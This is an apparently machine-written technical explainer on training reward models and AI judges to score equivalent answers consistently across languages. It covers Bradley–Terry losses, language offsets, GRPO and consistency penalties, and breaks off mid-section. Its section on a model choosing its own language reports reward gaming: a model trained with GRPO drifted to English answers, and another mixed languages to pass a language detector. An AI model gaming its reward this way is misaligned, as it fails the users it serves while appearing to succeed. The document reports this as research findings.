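# Training reward models and AI judges to score the same answer alike in different languages

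## Reward models, judges and the same answer in two languages

A reward model is trained to give responses numerical scores, which developers use to select or reinforce a language model's outputs. A judge is a language model prompted or fine-tuned to grade a response or choose between two. Both stand in for human raters, who cannot read every response that training and testing produce. Both tend to score the same answer differently in different languages. For example, the same explanation may get a middling score in English and a high one in Hindi.

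Cross-lingual consistency training adds a consistency penalty to the training loss. The penalty grows as an evaluator's outputs on matching inputs in several languages differ more. Some versions instead make the internal representations from which the evaluator computes its scores more similar across languages.

### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models start as ordinary language models. Developers add a small layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of a response into a single number. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA built theirs this way in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, starting from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. They trained it on comparisons in which three to five annotators read two responses to the same prompt and marked one as slightly better, better or much better than the other.

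To get from comparisons to scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of contests from 1952. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, every item has a hidden strength $p > 0$, and the observed choices are a noisy reflection of those strengths. The probability that item $i$ beats item $j$ is $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$ turns this into $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss for one comparison is then

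$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the response the annotators chose (the winner), $y_l$ the one they rejected (the loser), $r(x,y)$ the score the model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\log$ the natural logarithm. If both responses get the same score, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and rises to 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss over the dataset.

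A reward model trained on pairwise comparisons still scores pointwise, meaning it takes one response at a time and returns a number. A pairwise evaluator takes two responses together and picks the better one. Reward models can also learn from pointwise labels. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained some of their reward models on summaries that people had rated good or bad, using the standard binary classification loss.

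Judges work in both formats. *M-Prometheus* (Pombal, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) calls them direct assessment, where the judge writes feedback and ends with a score, and pairwise comparison, where it ends with the better of two responses. *When Languages Disagree* (Fu and Lu, 2026) describes a pointwise judge as receiving a response and a context, which contains a role description, a rubric and instructions on the output format, and returning a judgment. Writing feedback takes more computation than scoring with a reward model. Wang and colleagues put a reward model's work at the equivalent of generating one token (a word or piece of a word), while a judge may write hundreds. Some recent systems fall between reward models and judges. Jev, which *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (Liu, Fan and Fu, 2026) tested as a judge, outputs probabilities over the possible verdicts without writing any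 text.

Scores have four main uses. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes a response, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. In best-of-$n$ selection, the unchanged language model writes $n$ responses, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Scores can also build new preference pairs. In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) sampled four responses per prompt, kept the highest- and lowest-scoring as winner and loser, and trained a language model on those pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that needs no reward model during training. Finally, a filter, such as a safety check, can let through every response that scores above a fixed threshold.

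### Why the preferences are mostly English

Human preference labels are scarce outside English. Each label requires a fluent reader to compare two responses and choose one. Wu and colleagues point out that developers should ideally collect new labels from time to time, because a language model trained for long against one reward model starts to exploit its flaws. Wang and colleagues list nine general-purpose preference datasets released between April 2022 and March 2025, of which only Open Assistant and their own are multilingual. Even in theirs, only 8,063 of the 40,476 comparisons are in languages other than English. Those comparisons cover 13 languages, and 30% of them are in Chinese.

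Like the data, many reward models and judges are built around a single language. *mR3* (Anugraha, Hung and colleagues, 2025) compares its models with 17 earlier ones, 13 of which were trained on only one language.

Someone who wants an evaluator for Hindi therefore has a few cheap options. One is to train on English comparisons and rely on a multilingual base model to transfer the skill to Hindi. Another is to machine-translate the English comparisons and train on the result. A third is to translate every response into English and score it with an English reward model, which *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) calls the "Translate-to-English reward". Pombal and colleagues avoided translation for part of their data by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet write instructions and responses of graded quality directly in five languages other than English,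 though the preferences in that data come from a model rather than a person.

Wu and colleagues state two assumptions behind relying on the base model. A good English response must remain good when translated into Spanish, and the reward model must understand Spanish, which its base model's multilingual training should ensure. They consider the first assumption mild, but concede that it can fail when the task depends on culture.

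### The transfer studies of 2024

In a 2024 study, Wu and colleagues trained reward models in one language and used them to improve language models in another. They tested this on summarization in six languages and open-ended dialogue in English, Spanish and Russian. In the best cases, human raters preferred the improved model to its starting point in more than 70% of comparisons. On summarization, with best-of-$n$ selection and a larger language model as judge, the transferred reward models averaged a 58.8% win rate across all 30 pairings of different languages. Reward models trained on machine-translated labels reached 57.5%.

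That difference is small. Surprisingly, a reward model from another language sometimes beat one trained in the target language. Wu and colleagues suspect that a same-language reward model picks up accidental word preferences, which the language model then learns to exploit, whereas a language model writing in Spanish seldom produces the English words that an English reward model happens to overvalue. Word counts alone predicted the scores slightly better when a reward model worked in its own language ($R^2$ of 0.65 against 0.63), which supports this explanation only weakly. All the languages in the study are also fairly well resourced.

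In a more controlled comparison, Hong and colleagues machine-translated 86,000 English preference pairs into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, and trained a separate reward model on each version, including the English original, using two base models of 3 billion parameters. They tested the reward models on translations of RewardBench, a benchmark in which an evaluator has to score the better of two responses higher. The English-trained model had higher average accuracy than the model trained in the test language in all eight comparisons, by 2.6 to 6.0 percentage points. Results varied widely by category. On Chinese reasoning items the English-trained models led by 27 and 17 points, but on Chinese chat they trailed by 14 and 11. Because the other models were trained on machine translations, part of the English advantage may come from translation having degraded their training data. The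 experiment therefore provides little evidence about how English labels would compare with labels from native speakers.

To explain their results, Hong and colleagues took the same passage in five languages and measured how far each reward model's internal states had collapsed toward a single direction. Training on English left these states closest to those of the base model, while training on Korean made them the most alike across languages. The base model whose states collapsed more also lost more accuracy with non-English training. This is a correlation across a handful of models, but it is a reason to be careful with any consistency training method that deliberately makes representations more similar, because representations can also become similar by losing information.

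Later work has confirmed that transfer happens but is incomplete. In *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) translated RewardBench into 23 languages with Google Translate, filtered the items with human help and tested 25 evaluators. Relative to English, performance fell by an average of 3% for judges and more than 8% for reward models that output scores. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) reports that English-trained reward models reached only 57% to 68% accuracy on translated forum comparisons in Korean, Thai and Chinese, against 50% for guessing.

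Broader training data helps somewhat. Anugraha and colleagues trained judges on 100,000 examples in 72 languages, and their 14-billion-parameter model scored 86.1% on MM-Eval, a benchmark in 18 languages. An earlier model of the same size, trained on only 4,000 examples in English, scored 84.0%. Because the newer model also had far more training examples, the two-point gain is not due only to the added languages.

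All of these figures measure how well an evaluator ranks responses, or how good a language model becomes when the evaluator guides it. An evaluator could do well on all of them and still score each Hindi response a full point higher than the same response in English.

### One answer, two scores

Suppose a user asks why bread dough has to rest, and a language model replies: "Yeast needs time to make gas, so leave the dough for an hour." A translator puts the question and the reply into Hindi, where the reply reads: "खमीर को गैस बनाने में समय लगता है, इसलिए आटे को एक घंटे के लिए रख दें।" The two replies are parallel responses, versions of one response in several languages that are meant to say the same thing. Suppose also that there is a worse reply, which claims that resting makes no difference, again in both languages. An invented reward model gives these scores:

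| | English | Hindi | Score gap (Hindi minus English) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better reply | 2.0 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| Worse reply | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Margin (better minus worse) | 1.5 | 1.7 | |

The score gap is the difference between the scores that one evaluator gives to parallel responses in two languages. The language offset is the part of that gap that is the same for every item. If the gap between Hindi and English averages 1.0 over thousands of replies, the offset is 1.0. If two of those replies have gaps of 1.1 and 0.9, the remaining +0.1 and −0.1 are specific to those replies. The margin is the score of the better response minus the score of the worse one, within one language.

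Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, split scores in a similar way. Without their extra term for how uncertain the model is about a text, the score of response $i$ in language $\ell$ is

$$r_{i,\ell} = f_i + b_\ell + e_{i,\ell},$$

where $f_i$ depends only on the content, $b_\ell$ only on the language, and $e_{i,\ell}$ is whatever is left over. The offset between Hindi and English is $b_{\text{hi}} - b_{\text{en}}$. Subtracting the worse reply's score from the better one's within Hindi cancels $b_{\text{hi}}$, so an offset of any size leaves the margins as they were. The margins in the table differ by 0.2 only because of the leftovers.

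A measured gap also depends on what the researchers translated. Zhou and colleagues scored the instruction and the response together in each language. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) describes a different test, which keeps the prompt in its original language and translates only the response. A low score may be appropriate in this test, because users may not want a reply in another language. Wang and colleagues told their annotators to penalize replies in a language the user would not expect.

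Training could make the scores, the margins or the verdicts agree across languages. Matching scores is the strictest requirement. The cultural-awareness study grades it as $e^{-k|\Delta|}$, where $\Delta$ is the score difference and $k$ is a constant that sets how fast the grade falls from 1 toward 0. If only the margins have to match, all Hindi scores can be higher, as long as the gap between the better and worse replies stays the same. Pairwise verdicts agree if the same reply wins in both languages, as it does in the table. Equal scores on both replies guarantee equal margins, and equal margins guarantee the same winner, but the reverse is not true in either case.

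Threshold verdicts behave differently because they depend on the score itself. With a cut-off of 2.5, the better reply about dough passes in Hindi and fails in English. Zhou and colleagues give a real case from a safety test, a loaded question about free speech. The reward model preferred the same response in both English and Ukrainian, but the filter removed the rejected response in English, where it scored −4.51, and let it through in Ukrainian, where it scored +3.57.

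For judges that return only a verdict, researchers count how often the verdicts match across languages. Fu and Lu measure the share of language pairs in which the judge reaches the same verdict on an item. If it answers "correct" in three languages and "incorrect" in a fourth, three of the six pairs match and the agreement is 0.5. Liu and colleagues instead compared each language with English and found that GPT-6.1 repeated its English verdict on 97.8% of candidate answers. Neither method measures whether the verdicts are right. Fu and Liu (2025) warn in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* that a judge can be highly consistent by making the same mistake in every language, so they report accuracy alongside consistency.

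## Why preference training leaves the gap, and when the gap matters

Ordinary preference training compares replies within one language, so it doesn't teach the model to score two languages on a common scale. Whether that matters depends on how a developer uses the scores.

### The offset drops out of the loss

Take a reward model $r$ and add a constant $b(\ell)$ to every score in language $\ell$, so that $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + b(\ell)$ for every response $y$ in that language. If the winner and the loser of a comparison are both in $\ell$, then

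$$r'(x,y_w) - r'(x,y_l) = \big[r(x,y_w) + b(\ell)\big] - \big[r(x,y_l) + b(\ell)\big] = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l).$$

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on this difference in scores, so it is the same for $r$ and $r'$. In the bread-dough example, the Hindi replies scored 3.1 and 1.4, which gives a loss of 0.17. Scores of 13.1 and 11.4 would give the same loss. The derivative of the loss with respect to $b(\ell)$ is zero everywhere, so training on more comparisons of this kind does not help close the gap.

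Preference training can leave a gap between the scores of any two groups of items that the comparisons don't link. The review *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains that adding one constant to every item's strength leaves all the win probabilities unchanged. The data determine the strengths up to that single constant only if the comparisons link all the items into one connected graph. English-only and Hindi-only comparisons form two unconnected graphs, so all the scores in one language can shift by a constant without changing the fit to the data. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives a similar example for reward models, in which training data that never compare a poem with a program provide no basis for comparing their scores.

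The preference loss does not push the offset between English and Hindi scores toward zero. A neural network shares most of its weights between languages, so training on English also changes the Hindi scores. The size of the resulting offset depends on the base model and the course of training, and it may turn out to be small.

Comparisons between Hindi and English replies would put their scores on a common scale, but annotators who see both will often prefer the one in the user's language, as the HelpSteer3-Preference annotators were instructed to do. A model trained on such labels learns which language a reply should be in, not that equally good replies deserve equal scores.

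Pointwise labels constrain the language offset $b(\ell)$. With binary cross-entropy, the derivative of the loss with respect to $b(\ell)$ is the model's average predicted probability of "good" in that language minus the actual share of good labels, so training pushes the two to match. But if Hindi annotators are more generous than English ones, the model will learn to score Hindi answers more generously.

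The Bradley–Terry loss does depend on the spread of the scores. If a share $p$ of annotators prefer the better reply, the loss is lowest at a margin of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 2.2 when 90% of annotators agree and 1.1 when 75% do. So if agreement falls from 90% to 75% for the Hindi versions of the same replies, perhaps because translation blurred the difference, the Hindi margins will be half as large. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) shows more generally that the likelihood depends only on the reward weights divided by the noise in people's choices. Without a further constraint, the choices are not enough to distinguish a weak preference from a noisy annotator.

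### Where the offset cancels

Take the earlier split of a score into content $f$ and language $b_\ell$, drop the leftovers, and add a factor $a_\ell > 0$ that stretches or compresses the scores in language $\ell$. A response then scores $a_\ell f + b_\ell$. The effect of each language term depends on the use:

| Use of the score | Shift $b_\ell$ | Stretch $a_\ell$ |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the best of several replies in one language | Cancels | Cancels |
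| Reinforcement learning with scores normalized within a one-language group | Cancels | Cancels almost exactly |
| The same, without dividing by the standard deviation | Cancels | Changes the size of updates |
| KL-regularized optimum, one language | Cancels | Changes the effective $\beta$ |
| One threshold for all languages | Changes who passes | Changes who passes |
| Replies in different languages competing | Favors a language | Can favor a language |
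| Language model free to choose its language | Changes the odds of each language | Changes the odds of each language |

The group-normalized case is common because of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to each prompt and judges each against the others. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in automatic rewards, give the quantity that drives each update as

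$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G) + \epsilon},$$

where $G$ is the number of responses in the group and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If all the responses are in Hindi, a Hindi offset raises $r_i$ and the mean equally and leaves the standard deviation alone. A stretch multiplies the top and the bottom by the same factor. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the standard deviation, so a language with a wider spread of scores gets larger updates.

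Many other methods maximize the expected score minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the trained model has moved from its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The model that does this best is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}.$$

When every possible response to $x$ is in one language, the offset multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by $e^{b_\ell/\beta}$, so it cancels. The stretch remains, and since $e^{a_\ell f/\beta} = e^{f/(\beta/a_\ell)}$, training in language $\ell$ behaves as though the developer had chosen $\beta/a_\ell$ instead of $\beta$. If $\beta = 0.5$ and the content of two replies differs by 1.5 points, training multiplies the odds of the better reply by about 20 when $a_\ell = 1$, but by only 4.5 when $a_\ell = 0.5$. If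 Hindi has the lower $a_\ell$, a developer who sets one $\beta$ for all languages would give Hindi users a less improved model, even after removing the offset completely.

If the responses to a prompt can be in several languages, the offset no longer factors out. It multiplies the odds of Hindi over English by $e^{(b_{\text{hi}} - b_{\text{en}})/\beta}$. Suppose the starting model answers an English question in Hindi once in a thousand times, the content is equally good in both languages, and the offset is 1.0. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal model answers in Hindi about 96% of the time. Real training stops well short of this optimum, but it pushes the model in the same direction.

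### CroCo: ranking within each language is enough

In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) make the best-developed case for ignoring offsets. They argue that preference tuning needs only a consistent ranking within each language, even if scores are not comparable between languages. Their method, CroCo, tunes multilingual models on their own outputs. They translated 20,000 English instructions into six other European languages and had a language model write 64 responses to each instruction in each language. They scored the responses with a reward model that had a multilingual base but was trained only on English preference data. The highest-scoring response became the winner, and the response closest to two standard deviations below the mean score became the loser. They then trained the language model on these pairs with DPO.

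Within one language, this procedure picks the same two responses even if all the scores for a prompt are shifted or stretched, because each score stays the same number of standard deviations from the mean. DPO then uses only which of the two was preferred, not by how much.

The larger of the two models, EuroLLM-9B, improved on a suite of language-understanding tests in 10 of 14 settings (seven languages, each trained alone and jointly), with changes between −1.3 and +3.6 points. The 3-billion-parameter model's scores stayed within 0.6 points of where they started. On open-ended prompts, one judge preferred the jointly trained models to the versions they started from in all seven languages, with win rates from 54% to 66%. With a different judge, the smaller model's win rate was below 50% in Danish and English.

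These results show that English preferences can be useful for training in other European languages. They are weaker evidence that offsets are harmless, because the offsets here were small. The reward model's average scores for EuroLLM-9B's responses differed between languages by at most about 0.9 points, compared with a spread of about 6 points within each language. If the scores follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would raise the share of responses above a mid-scale threshold only from 50% to 56%. The averages also come from different responses in each language, so they mix any offset with real differences in quality. By contrast, in the safety example from Zhou and colleagues, the English and Ukrainian scores for a single response differed by 8 points, although that was a selected case and scales vary between reward models.

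The joint training also seems to have compared answers across languages. The formula for the joint dataset only pools the pairs from each language, but in a test of prompt language, Zhang and colleagues describe pairs with the winner in one language and the loser in another. An offset between languages would matter for such pairs. Each language was the winner's about as often as the loser's, which again suggests that the offset was small. The test found that the prompt should match the winner's language. EuroLLM-9B gained 0.8 points in French when the prompt matched the winner's language and lost 4.7 when it matched the loser's.

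The evidence on how well the reward model ranks responses is also incomplete. The model picked the better response on 88.2% of the translated pairs in M-RewardBench, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly measure its ranking accuracy in each language of their own study.

### Best-of-L: the best answer in any language

Other systems do compare scores across languages. In *Best-of-L*, Rajaee, Choenni and colleagues (2026) had language models solve the same school mathematics problem in eight languages, once in each. A reward model, which they call a verifier, scored all eight solutions, and the system returned the highest-scoring one. They call this cross-lingual outcome reward modeling because the verifier scores whole solutions rather than individual steps.

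The verifier was trained on about 88,000 solutions labeled correct or incorrect by their final answers, with equal numbers of each label in every language. Its loss was binary cross-entropy, so the labels did constrain the offsets by pushing its average predicted probability toward one half in every language. Parallel solutions could still get different scores, and Rajaee and colleagues do not report scores for them.

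For all six models tested, choosing among solutions in eight languages scored 7 to 13 points higher than choosing among eight solutions in one language, averaged over the languages. Weak languages lower that average, such as Thai, where Aya-Expanse reached only 37%. Choosing among eight English solutions beat choosing across eight languages for every model, by 0.4 to 6.0 points. Mixing languages beat English only when the number of samples was small.

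Scores that aren't comparable across languages may explain part of this shortfall. The models answered 89–97% of the problems correctly in at least one of the eight languages, but the rate at which the verifier chose a correct answer was 4 to 12 points lower. Some of those misses may occur because the verifier scores wrong answers in one language too high. Others are probably ordinary grading errors, and the experiment cannot separate the two. An offset between languages could even help here, because a verifier that overrates English would favor the language in which the models are most often right.

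The same problem arises in training when one GRPO group contains several languages. If the four dough replies are in a single group, with scores of 2.0 and 0.5 in English and 3.1 and 1.4 in Hindi, the good reply gets an advantage of 1.43 in Hindi and only 0.26 in English. If each language had its own group, both good replies would get 1.

Guo, Wakaki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization*, mix languages in this way on purpose, because a model may get a fact right in French but wrong in Japanese. Their reward is the similarity between a response and a reference answer, and they found that it differs systematically between language pairs even when the meaning is the same. Before training, they therefore measured the average similarity of 30 translated pairs for each pair of languages. One version of their method subtracts from the reward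 the difference between that average and the overall mean. Compared with ordinary GRPO, the full method raised a small Qwen model's average over five benchmarks from 30.4 to 32.2, but gained only 0.1 and 0.2 points on a Llama and a Gemma model. The comparison does not isolate the effect of this calibration, because ordinary GRPO also differed in keeping each group of responses in one language.

CroCo and Best-of-L are therefore consistent. A developer who builds training pairs separately in each language can leave the offset alone, but one who picks the best answer across languages needs to measure or remove it.

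### When the language model picks the language

Guo and colleagues assigned a language to each response and gave no reward to responses in any other language. Without such a rule, a language model can raise its reward by switching languages.

Something like this may have happened at the Indian company Gnani.AI. Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, used GRPO to train a 30-billion-parameter model for English and eight Indian languages. The tasks were mathematics, structured outputs, workplace tools and multiple-choice questions, and the reward contained no term for language. In 1,148 groups where answers to the same prompt included both Latin and Indian scripts, those in Latin script earned 0.168 more reward on average. After training, the model gave 91.7% of its answers in English on a reading test in Indian languages, up from 8.7%, and its score on that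 test had fallen from 36.5 to 17.2.

Script may not have caused this difference, because the answers in a group also differed in correctness, length and format. The difference shrank to 0.066 when Raj and colleagues included very short answers. Most of the difference came from structured outputs and workplace tools, where the checks accept English field names and never require an answer in the user's language. Scoring matched translations would show how much of the difference is due to script alone, but Raj and colleagues did not run that test.

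Adding a reward for the right language has not worked reliably. Raj and colleagues trained a sibling model with extra Indian-language tasks and a bonus of up to 0.3 for words in the requested script. Its task scores recovered, but on one translated instruction test the share of output in the right script fell from 95.1% to 84.6%. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) describes a model trained with both a language-consistency reward and a judge's reward for its reasoning. The model often mixed Chinese and English into its reasoning while including enough of the target language to pass a coarse language detector.

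### A checker that rejects correct Japanese answers

The most detailed measurements of language-dependent reward errors come from mathematics. Zhou, Jiang and Zhou (2026), in *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR*, studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program compares the final answer with a key. Their program uses an exact-match rule, so the findings do not directly apply to learned reward models.

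They sampled eight answers to each of 80 problems in English, Japanese and Chinese from three language models. A more careful program, which treats different ways of writing a number as equal, decided which answers were really correct. The exact-match checker never accepted a wrong answer, but it rejected many correct ones:

| Share of correct answers rejected | English | Japanese | Chinese | Highest minus lowest |
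|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5% | 14.3% | 11.1% | 23.4 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.2% | 64.2% | 7.3% | 56.9 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 34.2% | 9.0% | 8.4% | 25.8 points |

Which language fares worst depends on the model because the errors come from the model's formatting habits. Of the 308 correct Japanese answers from Qwen3-8B that the checker rejected, 307 had angle brackets around the number. When Zhou, Jiang and Zhou asked for a bare number on a separate set of 20 problems, the difference between languages almost disappeared.

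They conclude that the range of error rates across languages, not the average error rate, biases a multilingual language model during training. They argue that frequent rejections in a language give the model a systematic negative signal about correct answers.

Whether it does depends on the grouping. Gupta and Joshi show that errors that depend only on whether an answer is correct multiply the difference in expected reward between right and wrong answers by $J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$, where $\rho^+$ is the share of wrong answers accepted and $\rho^-$ the share of correct answers rejected. For Qwen3-8B, $J$ is 0.88 in English and 0.36 in Japanese. Within a group of Japanese answers, this acts like a smaller stretch $a_\ell$, and correct answers still earn more on average than wrong ones. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), noisy rewards with $J$ above zero tend to slow training rather than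 change where it ends. Gupta and Joshi add that under a fixed budget or a KL penalty, such errors can also lower the final accuracy. Performance in Japanese might then fall behind English without getting worse. The bracket errors are also predictable, so the model could earn the missing reward by dropping the brackets.

The only before-and-after comparison of training with this checker does not settle the question. Zhou, Jiang and Zhou tested a model on 17 prompts, with four answers to each. After training, true accuracy rose from 64.7% to 73.5%, a difference of six answers. It rose in all three languages, including Japanese, where it went from 75.0% to 87.5%. The gap between the checker's highest and lowest error rates across languages grew from 41.7 to 50.0 points, so training did not remove the checker's bias, but there is no sign that the bias held Japanese back. Comparing against a model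 trained with the more careful program would have been a better test.

The danger is greater when a group contains answers in different languages. Zhou, Jiang and Zhou found that one run gave no learning signal because every answer in a group received the same reward, and they restored the signal in another run by mixing languages and difficulty levels within groups. With this checker, however, mixing languages would penalize Japanese answers far more than their accuracy warrants. Qwen3-8B answered correctly 95% of the time in English and 75% in Japanese, but its average reward would be 0.83 in English and 0.27 in Japanese.

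## The loss functions and what each one forces to agree

Consistency training usually minimizes a sum of two terms:

$$L = L_{\text{preference}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{consistency}}.$$

The first term is an ordinary loss on labeled data, such as the Bradley–Terry loss. The second compares the model's outputs on parallel responses and needs no labels. The weight $\lambda \ge 0$ sets how much the second term counts, and $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary preference training.

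What has to agree across languages depends on the second term. To compare the options, take the bread-dough replies again, but let the worse Hindi reply score 2.6 instead of 1.4. The reward model now scores both Hindi replies higher than the English ones and also separates them less clearly:

| | English | Hindi | Score gap (Hindi minus English) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better reply | 2.0 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
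| Worse reply | 0.5 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| Margin | 1.5 | 0.5 | |

### Matching the scores

The most direct penalty is the squared score gap, averaged over parallel responses:

$$L_{\text{score}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x^a, y^a) - r(x^b, y^b)\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $(x^a, y^a)$ and $(x^b, y^b)$ are the same prompt and response in languages $a$ and $b$. The penalty summed over the two dough replies is $1.1^2 + 2.1^2 = 1.21 + 4.41 = 5.62$.

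If the first term is a Bradley–Terry loss on comparisons within one language, even a tiny $\lambda$ is enough to remove the offset. The offset doesn't affect the preference loss, so the total loss is lowest when the average gap on the parallel data is zero. A small $\lambda$ only makes training take longer to reach that point. The rest of the gap does affect the margins, so for that part $\lambda$ sets a trade-off between fitting the labels and agreeing across languages.

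Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, trained a reward model with this penalty, but on English paraphrases instead of translations. For a response $y$ with human score $s$ and a machine-written paraphrase $\tilde y$, their loss is

$$\big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2,$$

with $\alpha = 10$ in the role of $\lambda$. Only the original response has a label. The resulting model kept its rankings better when the inputs were altered, including in ways that it had not met in training. There appears to be no published reward model for chat responses that uses the same penalty on translations and then tests for a smaller score gap.

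As a comparison, Wu and colleagues also trained a model that simply copied the label to the paraphrase. Writing $r$ and $\tilde r$ for the two scores, that loss is

$$(r - s)^2 + (\tilde r - s)^2 = 2\Big(\frac{r + \tilde r}{2} - s\Big)^2 + \frac{(r - \tilde r)^2}{2}.$$

The last term is a score penalty with a fixed weight, so a developer who copies pointwise labels to translations already applies a mild consistency penalty. Copying pairwise labels does not penalize the offset, because both replies in each translated comparison are in the same language.

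A variant of the score penalty treats parallel responses as a tie. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MuRating*, used it to train a model that scores web documents in 18 languages, so that a developer can pick the best ones for training a language model. With $\Delta$ for the gap between a document's scores in two languages, their penalty is

$$L_{\text{parallel}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta) - \log\sigma(-\Delta).$$

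The tie loss is the Bradley–Terry loss for two comparisons of the same pair with opposite winners. It is lowest, at 1.39, when the gap $\Delta$ is 0. It rises by about $\Delta^2/4$ for small gaps and in proportion to $|\Delta|$ for large ones, so bad data affects it less than it affects a squared penalty. If a faulty translation produces a gap of 8 points, the slope of the squared penalty is 16, while the slope of the tie loss is always below 1.

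Chen and colleagues began with 300,000 English document pairs that other models had compared for quality. They translated some of these to make 150,000 pairs with both documents in the same non-English language and 150,000 pairs with the two documents in different languages. Each translated pair kept the preference from the English original. They applied the tie loss, with $\lambda = 0.5$, to another 75,000 pairs, each containing the same document in two languages. On 10,000 parallel documents, the resulting model's scores agreed more closely between languages than those of a model trained without the mixed-language and parallel pairs.

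This is the closest published test of a penalty on score differences between translations. The model learns from comparisons, as a reward model does, but it scores documents without a prompt. The experiment also added tied translation pairs and mixed-language comparisons at the same time. Mixed-language comparisons with copied labels put the languages on a common scale by themselves, so the contribution of the tie loss is unknown.

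### Matching the margins

A looser penalty compares only the margins:

$$L_{\text{margin}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(m^a - m^b\big)^2\Big], \qquad m^a = r(x^a, y_w^a) - r(x^a, y_l^a).$$

In the example it is $(1.5 - 0.5)^2 = 1.0$.

The score penalty contains the margin penalty. Let $d_w = 1.1$ and $d_l = 2.1$ be the score gaps of the better and worse replies, and $\bar d = 1.6$ their mean. Then

$$d_w^2 + d_l^2 = 2\bar d^{\,2} + \frac{(d_w - d_l)^2}{2}, \qquad 5.62 = 5.12 + 0.50.$$

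In this example, about 91% of the score penalty (5.12) comes from the average gap, the shift that both replies share, and the other 0.50 comes from the difference in margins. If the average gap over thousands of replies were also 1.6, a developer could remove the 5.12 without any training by subtracting 1.6 from every Hindi score. The Hindi scores here would become 1.5 and 1.0, each half a point from its English counterpart. Removing the remaining 0.50 would require training or a more elaborate correction.

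For $n$ parallel responses with gaps $d_1, \dots, d_n$, the identity becomes

$$\sum_i d_i^2 = n\,\bar d^{\,2} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i<j}(d_i - d_j)^2.$$

The last sum covers every pair of responses, including responses to different prompts. A margin penalty that compares only responses to the same prompt is even looser, because it would allow Hindi scores to be 2 points too high on cooking questions and 1 point too low on medical ones.

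Whether that is acceptable depends on how the scores are used. The stretch $a_\ell$ changes the effective strength of KL-regularized training, so a margin penalty helps there by evening it out across languages, but it does nothing for a safety filter that applies one threshold to every language. Zhang and colleagues' CroCo method uses only the order of scores within a language, so it would need neither penalty as long as that order is right.

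Margins may also change less in translation than scores do. Chen and colleagues translated 200 pairs of English texts into Arabic and another 200 into Spanish, then had GPT-4o judge the originals and translations. Its grades for single texts, on a scale from 1 to 10, varied considerably between languages, especially in the 3 to 6 range, but its preferences between two texts hardly changed. Part of this stability may come from the format, since a preference close to 0% or 100% has little room to change.

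Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, are the main example of margin matching in training. They applied it to a language model's own probabilities, with no separate reward model. Their margin between a safe response $y_w$ and an unsafe response $y_l$ is

$$\text{RG} = \frac{1}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l \mid x),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the language model gives a response and $|y|$ is the response's length in tokens. They compute $\text{RG}^d$ for English with a frozen copy of the model, compute $\text{RG}^t$ for the other language with the model in training, and minimize

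$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\beta\,\text{RG}^t - \text{RG}^d\big)^2\Big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\big\lVert h^d - h^d_{\text{ref}}\big\rVert^2\Big].$$

The second term keeps the model's internal states on English prompts, $h^d$, close to those of the frozen copy.

The first term is zero when $\text{RG}^t = \text{RG}^d/\beta$, so the loss makes the margins equal only if $\beta = 1$. Ordinary preference training with DPO always pushes the two responses further apart, but the gradient of this loss changes sign once the margin exceeds its target, which pushes them back together. This protects against overfitting to badly translated pairs, but it also shrinks a margin that should be larger in Hindi than in English.

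### Matching the verdict probabilities

Some judges return a verdict instead of a score. Let $P$ be the judge's probabilities over the possible verdicts in English and $Q$ its probabilities in Hindi. The symmetric KL penalty is

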